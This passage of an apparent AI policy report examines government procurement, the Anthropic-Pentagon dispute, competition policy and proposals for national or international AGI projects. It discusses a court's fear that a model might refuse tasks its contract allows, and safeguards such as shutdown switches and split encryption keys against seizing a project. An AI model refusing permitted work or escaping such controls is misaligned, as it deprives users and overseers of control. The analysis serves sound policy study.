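When both measures are combined, as in the last row, total investment is the same as it would be without any policy, but the careful team does the investing, a result neither measure achieves alone.

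A tax of more than 20 per cent on the less careful team would also put the careful team ahead, and investment would fall to about 6. That is a better result if the government can collect the tax, but a 20 per cent tax that it expects to collect only half the time works like the 10 per cent tax in the table. A purchase has the advantage that the government can inspect the system while it can still refuse delivery. Both measures depend on a trustworthy test of which team is careful.

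### Ways to buy what does not exist yet

The European Commission described one method, pre-commercial procurement, in 2007. A public body pays several firms to propose solutions, then pays the best of them to build prototypes, and finally pays the remaining firms to produce and test a small first batch. The firms usually keep the intellectual property, and the public body holds a separate competition if it wants to buy the finished product in quantity.

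Suppose a government pays five developers $2 million each for designs, three of them $10 million each for prototypes, and two of them $30 million each for test versions. It spends $100 million in total. Paying one developer for all three stages would cost $42 million, so the government spends an extra $58 million to compare approaches and finish with two possible suppliers.

The EU's 2014 procurement directive added the innovation partnership, which combines development and purchase. A public body can use it only when no existing product meets its need. It negotiates with candidates, signs with one or more of them and pays in instalments as they reach agreed targets. It can end the partnership or drop a partner after each stage. If the final product meets the agreed performance and price, the public body can buy it without another competition. This gives developers a stronger reason to take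 part than pre-commercial procurement does, but it makes a poor initial choice of partner more damaging.

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a future product that meets a published specification. The buyer pays nothing for failed research, so the developer bears that risk. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia. Manufacturers agreed to supply doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each, and the fund paid an extra $3.50 for each early dose. A manufacturer that promised 15 per cent of the target supply could get 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million.

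In 2020, the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that the programme had helped immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. However, the first two vaccines were almost ready when the programme began, so it is better evidence that a promise to buy can expand production than that it can bring about a distant invention. Health agencies also knew how to test a vaccine, whereas nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a frontier model could cause a catastrophe. A developer competing for a large contract would have a strong incentive to game a weak test.

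The closest current case in AI is probably the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. Under its two-year agreement, Anthropic was to integrate and optimise AI across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These contracts pay developers mainly to adapt models to military work, so they differ greatly from a prize for a safer kind of AI.

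### What governments require in practice

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told civilian agencies buying AI to avoid dependence on one vendor, protect government data and prefer American products (memorandum M-25-22). A companion memorandum requires them to test AI before relying on it for decisions with major effects on people's rights or safety. In December 2025, the office told agencies to require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral (M-26-04). These rules could make government services more reliable, but they do little to change how a developer trains its next frontier model.

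Agencies also gain little influence from the prices they pay. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the US government, to offer Claude to all three branches for $1. A customer paying $1 can't threaten to withhold much revenue, although the developer may hope for larger contracts later.

In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". He promised to replace "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism".

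European governments are more concerned about where a model comes from. The European Commission's Apply AI strategy, published in October 2025, encourages public bodies to buy European AI, especially open-source products. The EU can't always require this, because it and the United States have agreed through the World Trade Organization to treat each other's suppliers equally in many public contracts.

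Suppose European public bodies moved €1 billion of annual AI spending to domestic suppliers that charged 20 per cent more. Taxpayers would pay an extra €200 million, and European developers would gain €1.2 billion in revenue. That could help a company such as Mistral stay in business, but it would not pay for a frontier model.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law.

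On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that these threats conflict, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

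Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with it. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the reported safeguards in that deal as "safety theater".

Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The court also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

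The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they held that the law did not require a bad motive. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence work, including contractors' work, but does not ban it from the rest of the federal government.

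The courts also focused on different technical risks. Undisputed evidence in California showed that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see how it is used. The D.C. Circuit was concerned about restrictions that Anthropic might build in before delivery. Both courts could be right, because Anthropic trains each new version before delivering it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version before using it, which should reveal many unwanted refusals, though perhaps not all.

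On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

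If the September decision stands, its reasoning could apply to other developers, since they also train their models to refuse some requests. A developer that wanted defence contracts would then have a reason to build in fewer restrictions.

### How much leverage do contracts provide?

Anthropic's defence contract was worth at most $100 million a year. When the company signed it, that was about 4 per cent of its annual revenue, based on the first half of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $68 billion a year, and the same contract would have been worth about 0.15 per cent of that. Even if the whole $100 million were profit, Anthropic would lose money by accepting a condition that cost it more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue.

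Anthropic risked losing contractors and other customers as well as the contract itself. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said in March that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon-related work might be at risk, and multiple billions across the whole business. The table uses $500 million and $3 billion to illustrate those ranges. It assumes that Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue matches its third-quarter revenue, which would bring the 2026 total to about $50 billion.

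| Possible loss | Amount in 2026 | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The defence contract, at most | $0.1 billion | 0.2% |
| All Pentagon-related work | $0.5 billion | 1% |
| Effects on the whole business | $3 billion | 6% |

Rao made these estimates for a lawsuit in which Anthropic had to show serious harm. Days earlier, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) had told customers that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. The two statements are compatible because Rao's larger figure allowed for customers who read the restrictions more broadly than Amodei did. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work on a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration.

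Anthropic's revenue has grown enormously since then, but this doesn't prove the threat was empty, because the California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March, before their full effect was clear. The dispute shows that a developer may refuse a government's terms even when it expects to lose much more than the contract itself.

Ordinary contracts would have to be far larger to slow or redirect the race. In the contest, if AGI is worth $1 trillion, offering $200 million for an intermediate result would add only $100 million to the stronger team's $400 billion investment. Governments would have to buy $6.8 billion of Anthropic's services a year to provide a tenth of its current revenue. That is 68 times the maximum annual value of the defence contract.

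A small contract can still affect a developer's decisions when the change costs little. If a government required an independent security test costing $5 million, a developer might well accept it to win a $100 million contract, and its other customers would benefit too. But developers can make a separate version for the government. Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, has fewer usage restrictions than the commercial version, and its monitoring system cannot intervene. Requirements that apply only to such a version would not change the model everyone else uses.

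Governments have much more leverage over smaller suppliers. A $100 million contract would be a fifth of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. Public purchasing is therefore probably better at supporting a specialised product or a second supplier than at changing how the leading developers behave.

### Lock-in, favouritism and military demand

Some agencies stopped using Claude within days of Trump's order, but the Pentagon gave its own departments 180 days to remove it. Ordinary office work is probably easier to move to another model than software built into military systems. The government remained interested in Anthropic's best technology. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. A buyer that needs the most capable model has few alternatives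 when only four developers are at the frontier. Keeping a second supplier ready makes switching easier, but the government has to pay for testing and integration twice.

Public requirements also give officials a way to reward their friends. Hegseth promised that the Pentagon would move to "a better and more patriotic service", and the California court found that the government had made an example of a critic. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. If developers think political loyalty will decide who gets contracts, they will put more effort into pleasing officials and less into meeting a safety standard. Published criteria and independent testers would make favouritism harder, unless the criteria were political.

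The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the armed forces use a weapon. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. A private veto over lawful operations would also give a few developers the kind of power that makes concentration dangerous. But "any lawful use" offers little protection when the law has not caught up with the technology. An AI military that carried out every order would also remove a safeguard against coups.

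Procurement could therefore make the race more dangerous as well as faster. Suppose the careful team in the earlier example refuses the government's terms, so only the less careful team can win the contract. Its limit rises from 8 to 10, while the careful team's stays at 6. The government has then increased spending on the race and widened the less careful team's lead.

A government that wanted safety could buy it more directly, for instance by paying for independent tests, research on controlling AI or defences against cyberattacks. These purchases would not reward developers for reaching the frontier sooner, although some of the research might also make models more capable. They would also be affordable. One of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts was worth up to 20 times what Congress provided for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in fiscal year 2026.

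## Should governments break up, open up or combine the developers?

Taxes and contracts change what developers earn, but the market still determines how many developers there are and who controls them. Governments could intervene more directly by breaking developers up, loosening their suppliers' hold on them, giving more people access to computers and models, or combining the leading developers into one public project. These policies conflict, because competition policy is meant to preserve the rivalry that a joint project would end.

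### How cloud companies influence developers

A cloud company can influence a developer without buying it. The best public evidence comes from a Federal Trade Commission staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The commission ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships. According to public reports at the time, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion in it.

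In return for its investment, each cloud company received shares in the developer and, depending on the partnership, part of the developer's revenue, preferential treatment, or a chance to influence decisions through board seats and consultation rights. The developers agreed to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services in return for discounts and chips.

The staff described three dangers. A cloud company might limit other developers' access to computing and engineers. Contracts and technical barriers might stop a developer from changing supplier. A cloud company might also use private information about its partner's models, customers and revenue to build competing products. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two of the five commissioners dissented in part, including Andrew N. Ferguson, who became the commission's chairman three days later (Ferguson,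 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

Limiting these stakes would make cloud companies compete harder, but perhaps not much harder. Suppose a cloud company owns 20 per cent of a developer and also sells its own model. If it wins one of the developer's customers, worth $100 million in profit, its stake loses about $20 million in value. It might also lose $20 million in profit on the computing that the developer would have rented to serve that customer. The company then gains $60 million instead of $100 million, so it has less reason to pursue the customer. A ban on stakes would remove only the first of these $20 million losses.

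The main objection is that developers need the money. Amazon and Google have now invested about $41 billion in Anthropic, which had raised $141 billion in total by the time it filed to sell shares. Without their investment, there might have been one fewer frontier developer. A narrower rule could let cloud companies own shares but forbid exclusive contracts, board influence and the use of a partner's private data. That would address most of the staff's concerns while still letting developers raise money from cloud companies.

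### Cases since the study

In November 2024, after a judge had ruled that Google illegally monopolised online search, the US Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. It dropped this request in March 2025, warning that forced sales could have unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of new investments. In September 2025, the judge banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search and Gemini products and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he didn't break the company up.

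The Justice Department is also examining Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of an essential distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. The inquiry, which began under President Biden and may not lead to any action, also covers Nvidia's investments, its sales practices and whether it has pressured customers. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so the department could still challenge it before then.

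European regulators have relied more on access duties, which require a powerful company to let rivals use its services or reach its customers. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta for blocking rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. Six months later, it ordered Meta to restore their access while the case continued, because it thought the damage to competition might otherwise be irreparable (European Commission, 2026).

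The Commission may soon impose wider duties on the cloud arms of Amazon and Microsoft, which together have 55 per cent of the European cloud market. "Gatekeeper" status under the EU's Digital Markets Act would give them six months to make their services work with those of competitors and to stop locking customers in or favouring their own products, according to the Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*. Officials had planned to decide in November, but the decision was still pending in early December, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*.

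Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was not a merger it could review, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control. The CMA has since turned to how Microsoft sells its own AI. In October 2026, it proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the CMA impose rules on how the company bundles its Copilot assistant with programs such as Excel. Microsoft said all its products already work alongside competitors', according to *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* in The Indian Express. A final decision is due by February 2027.

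Without opening a formal investigation, the CMA also pressed Amazon and Microsoft to make it easier to switch cloud suppliers. Both have removed data transfer fees for customers who leave and started connecting their data centres with those of rivals, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *CMA consults on designating Microsoft with SMS under DMCC Act*.

Access duties are a safe choice for a government that can't predict how the market will develop. Gahntz recommends interoperability and lower switching costs in almost all of his four scenarios. But a start-up that can reach WhatsApp's users still has to pay for its model, so these duties mainly help companies that already have one. They also depend on regulators keeping up with the market. Amazon and Google's combined investment in Anthropic has nearly quadrupled since the American study. The Commission's fines on Google under the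 Digital Markets Act total €890 million, about what Google's parent company plans to invest every two days in 2026.

### Splitting a developer in two

None of these cases would split a frontier developer. A government could divide one into two companies, each with half the staff and chips, or separate a cloud business from the laboratory that develops models. Separating Google's laboratory from its cloud business would remove the cloud business's reason to disadvantage other developers. But the laboratory would lose its parent's chips and profits, and would have to raise money from the same sources as OpenAI and Anthropic.

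Dividing a developer like Anthropic would be harder to justify. If it spends $40 billion a year on compute, each half would have $20 billion but face the same cost of building a leading model. Both might fall behind, leaving fewer frontier developers than before. If both kept up, customers would gain another supplier, but in most theoretical models of racing, an extra rival increases the danger.

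### Public computers

Governments could provide computing while leaving the existing companies as they are. In January 2023, a US federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics and small companies access to computers, data and models. Anthropic now spends that much on compute in about three and a half weeks. The pilot programme, which opened in January 2024, is much smaller than the task force proposed and relies partly on computing time donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

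The European Union has a larger plan. In July 2026, EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) invited companies, investors and public bodies to build up to seven "AI gigafactories". The EU and its member states would act as anchor customers, promising to buy computing time so that private investors will risk building the sites. Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion* (2026) puts the public contribution at up to €10 billion, and the organisers hope for at least €20 billion more from investors.

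That would be roughly $34 billion in total, a little less than a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs. The chip counts lead to a similar conclusion.

| | Minimum computing capacity, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Four medium gigafactories at full size | 300,000 |
| Three large gigafactories at full size | 300,000 |
| All seven | 600,000 |
| OpenAI around the end of 2025 | About 1.7 million |

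At their minimum size, all seven sites together would have about a third of the capacity that OpenAI alone had years before the sites are due to open. The organisers expect to choose winners in 2027, and the winning sites then have up to 18 months to start operating at partial capacity. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that the organisers have already extended the deadline for medium sites to February 2027 because some governments needed more time to commit the money. Most of the public money has to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

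A developer with sole use of one large data centre could train a good model. At about 40 per cent of its top speed, an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 100,000 of them could perform the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into training GPT-5 in about 20 days. If final training used a tenth of the developer's research compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, the whole project would take about 200 days. That pace could keep a developer near the frontier, particularly if training methods continued to improve.

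The EU instead plans for the sites to serve researchers, public bodies and businesses, especially small ones. If 200 users shared a large site equally, each would have 500 chips and would need nearly eight months to repeat the final training of DeepSeek's V3. The gigafactories are therefore likely to support research, modified versions of existing models and everyday use. They will also bring more business to the chip makers. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*.

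### Public models and open weights

A government could instead pay for a model and publish its parameters. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model. They trained its largest version, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this version needed about 6 × 10²⁴, or about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

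Apertus was far from the frontier, whereas V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5. The comparison is a little unfair because V4-Pro came out later and the Swiss team excluded text from websites that had opted out. But it suggests that a public developer would need experienced engineers and the money to run many experiments, as well as access to computers.

The strongest argument for a public model holds even if private models are more capable. Like other open-weight models, a public model would protect users from losing access and let researchers repeat experiments. It could also limit what private developers charge for ordinary tasks.

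The main objection to publishing a model is that nobody can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. The risk is small if the model is well behind others that anyone can already download, but grows as it approaches the frontier. A government could test for dangerous capabilities before publishing and offer only supervised access to a model that failed. Users would then depend on the government much as they now depend on a company.

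### Government ownership

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public wealth fund that would own half of every large American AI company. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue would hand over stock to the fund, which would pay Americans an annual dividend of 5 per cent. Companies would also have to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. The bill would therefore break up companies such as Google while putting all the AI businesses partly under one owner.

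Sanders wants control as well as money. The fund would have voting shares and half the seats on each company's board, which it could use to block decisions, according to Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to take 50% stake in AI companies*. President Trump has also proposed that the government take stakes in AI companies, but Fortune (2026) reports that the White House hasn't said how large the stakes would be or how it would use them. Sanders's bill had no official cosponsors when he announced it.

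An investor who owns shares in competing developers has less reason to want them to race. Suppose two developers compete for customers worth $10 billion, and one could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent by spending $1 billion on an early release. Someone who owns only that developer expects to gain $2 billion, or $1 billion after the cost. A fund that owns half of each developer expects to gain $1 billion on one and lose $1 billion on the other, and its share of the cost is $500 million, so it should vote against the early release.

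The same arrangement would give seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, influence over every large AI company in the country. Senate confirmation is a real check, but a weak one when the president's party controls the Senate. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) agrees with Sanders that concentrated power is AI's most urgent risk but prefers a different remedy.

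Full nationalisation would go further. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich men should not control it. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes this, observing that every major technological revolution leads to calls for political control. That pattern is a good reason to be sceptical of such calls, but AI could still be more dangerous than earlier technologies.

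Combining all the American developers would end the race between them. In Gan's model, a lone developer would be as willing to wait as developers under a common rule. But in the earlier illustration of how rivals might stop a seizure of power, going from three developers to one roughly doubled the chance that the seizure would succeed. A national project would also not end the race with China, and might intensify it if Beijing saw the project as an attempt to gain a decisive advantage.

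### An international laboratory

An international project would share control among governments. The best-known model is CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954. Each member state has one vote on its council, and its founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Those rules suit particle physics, but in an AGI project they would give the largest contributor no more control than the smallest and could spread dangerous knowledge. CERN's annual budget would also pay for only about two weeks of Anthropic's compute.

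Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a different precedent. The United States and its allies created Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. An American company managed it and hired other companies to develop the technology. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but needed allies with another 12.5 per cent for important decisions. For some of these, the extra share needed fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them forever.

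Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969 and had almost no competition in international satellite communications for over a decade. Its history shows that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology even when it could act alone, but is much weaker evidence that a joint project could contain AGI. Intelsat's members wanted as many people as possible to use their satellites, and it eventually lost its near-monopoly to regional systems and fibre-optic cables. A reader of the online forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a project with many members might be unable to stop the technology from spreading.

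Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat rules. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision but would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

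The project would hire one or more existing developers and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would speed up development at first. Forethought accepts this because a project far ahead of its competitors could pause later without losing its lead. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument for an American lead, and it has the same weakness here, since outsiders might respond to the larger training runs by racing harder.

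### Could a member race in secret?

Members would have to ban frontier training outside the project. Countries that didn't join but accepted the ban would get cheap access to the project's models, a share of its equity and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

These incentives work only if the other members can detect cheating. Members that make chips or chipmaking machines could track where the largest orders went. But, as with deterrence by sabotage, a country could disguise training as ordinary commercial use, and better methods keep reducing the compute it would need. A ban would probably need inspectors inside large data centres, and its compute limit would have to fall over time.

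Cheating by the United States would be the most dangerous, because it would host half of the project's data centres. Forethought therefore proposes that the leaders of every founding country have access to switches that can shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt its models and divide control of them among the founding countries, if this is technically possible.

Cryptographers already know how to divide a key in this way. Suppose any two of three countries should be able to recover a secret number. A cryptographer can draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and give each country a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the number, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere, but two points fix the line. With a more complicated curve, any six of nine founders can recover the key.

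This protects a stored model better than one in use. Chips normally have to work with decrypted parameters, so a government that seized a running data centre might be able to copy the parameters. It could try to disconnect the switches first. The safeguards would make a takeover slower and more obvious, but couldn't guarantee that it would fail.

Forethought also proposes that the members renegotiate the treaty within five years of achieving AGI. The United States accepted a similar condition for Intelsat, and a new agreement in 1973 capped its share of the votes at 40 per cent. But a country that had gained decisive power from AGI would have much less reason to give up control.

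### How the options compare

The table shows the most likely effects of each option. The entries on speed and power rest mainly on theoretical arguments, because no government has tried most of these policies on frontier developers.

| Option | Number of frontier developers | Speed of development | Distribution of power | Spread of dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split a developer | Rises if the parts can keep up, otherwise falls | Probably faster if they keep up | Wider among developers, unchanged among chip makers | More places to steal or leak a model |
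| Limit cloud companies' stakes | Uncertain, because developers gain independence but lose funding | Slower if funding falls | Cloud companies lose influence | Little change |
| Access duties | Little change | Little change | Customers can leave more easily | Little change |
| Public computing, as planned | No change, though it could support one near the frontier | Slightly faster | Researchers and small firms gain, as do chip makers | Slight increase |
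| Public open-weight models | Little change | Uncertain | Users depend less on suppliers | Large and irreversible increase if near the frontier |
| Public stakes in every developer | Little change | Slower if the fund votes for restraint | Concentrated in whoever controls the fund | Little change |
| National project | One in that country | Slower at home, possibly faster between states | Concentrated in one government | Fewer places to steal a model |
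| International project | One among the members | Faster at first, with more room to pause later | Shared between governments, but unequally | Fewer projects to protect, but more countries with access |
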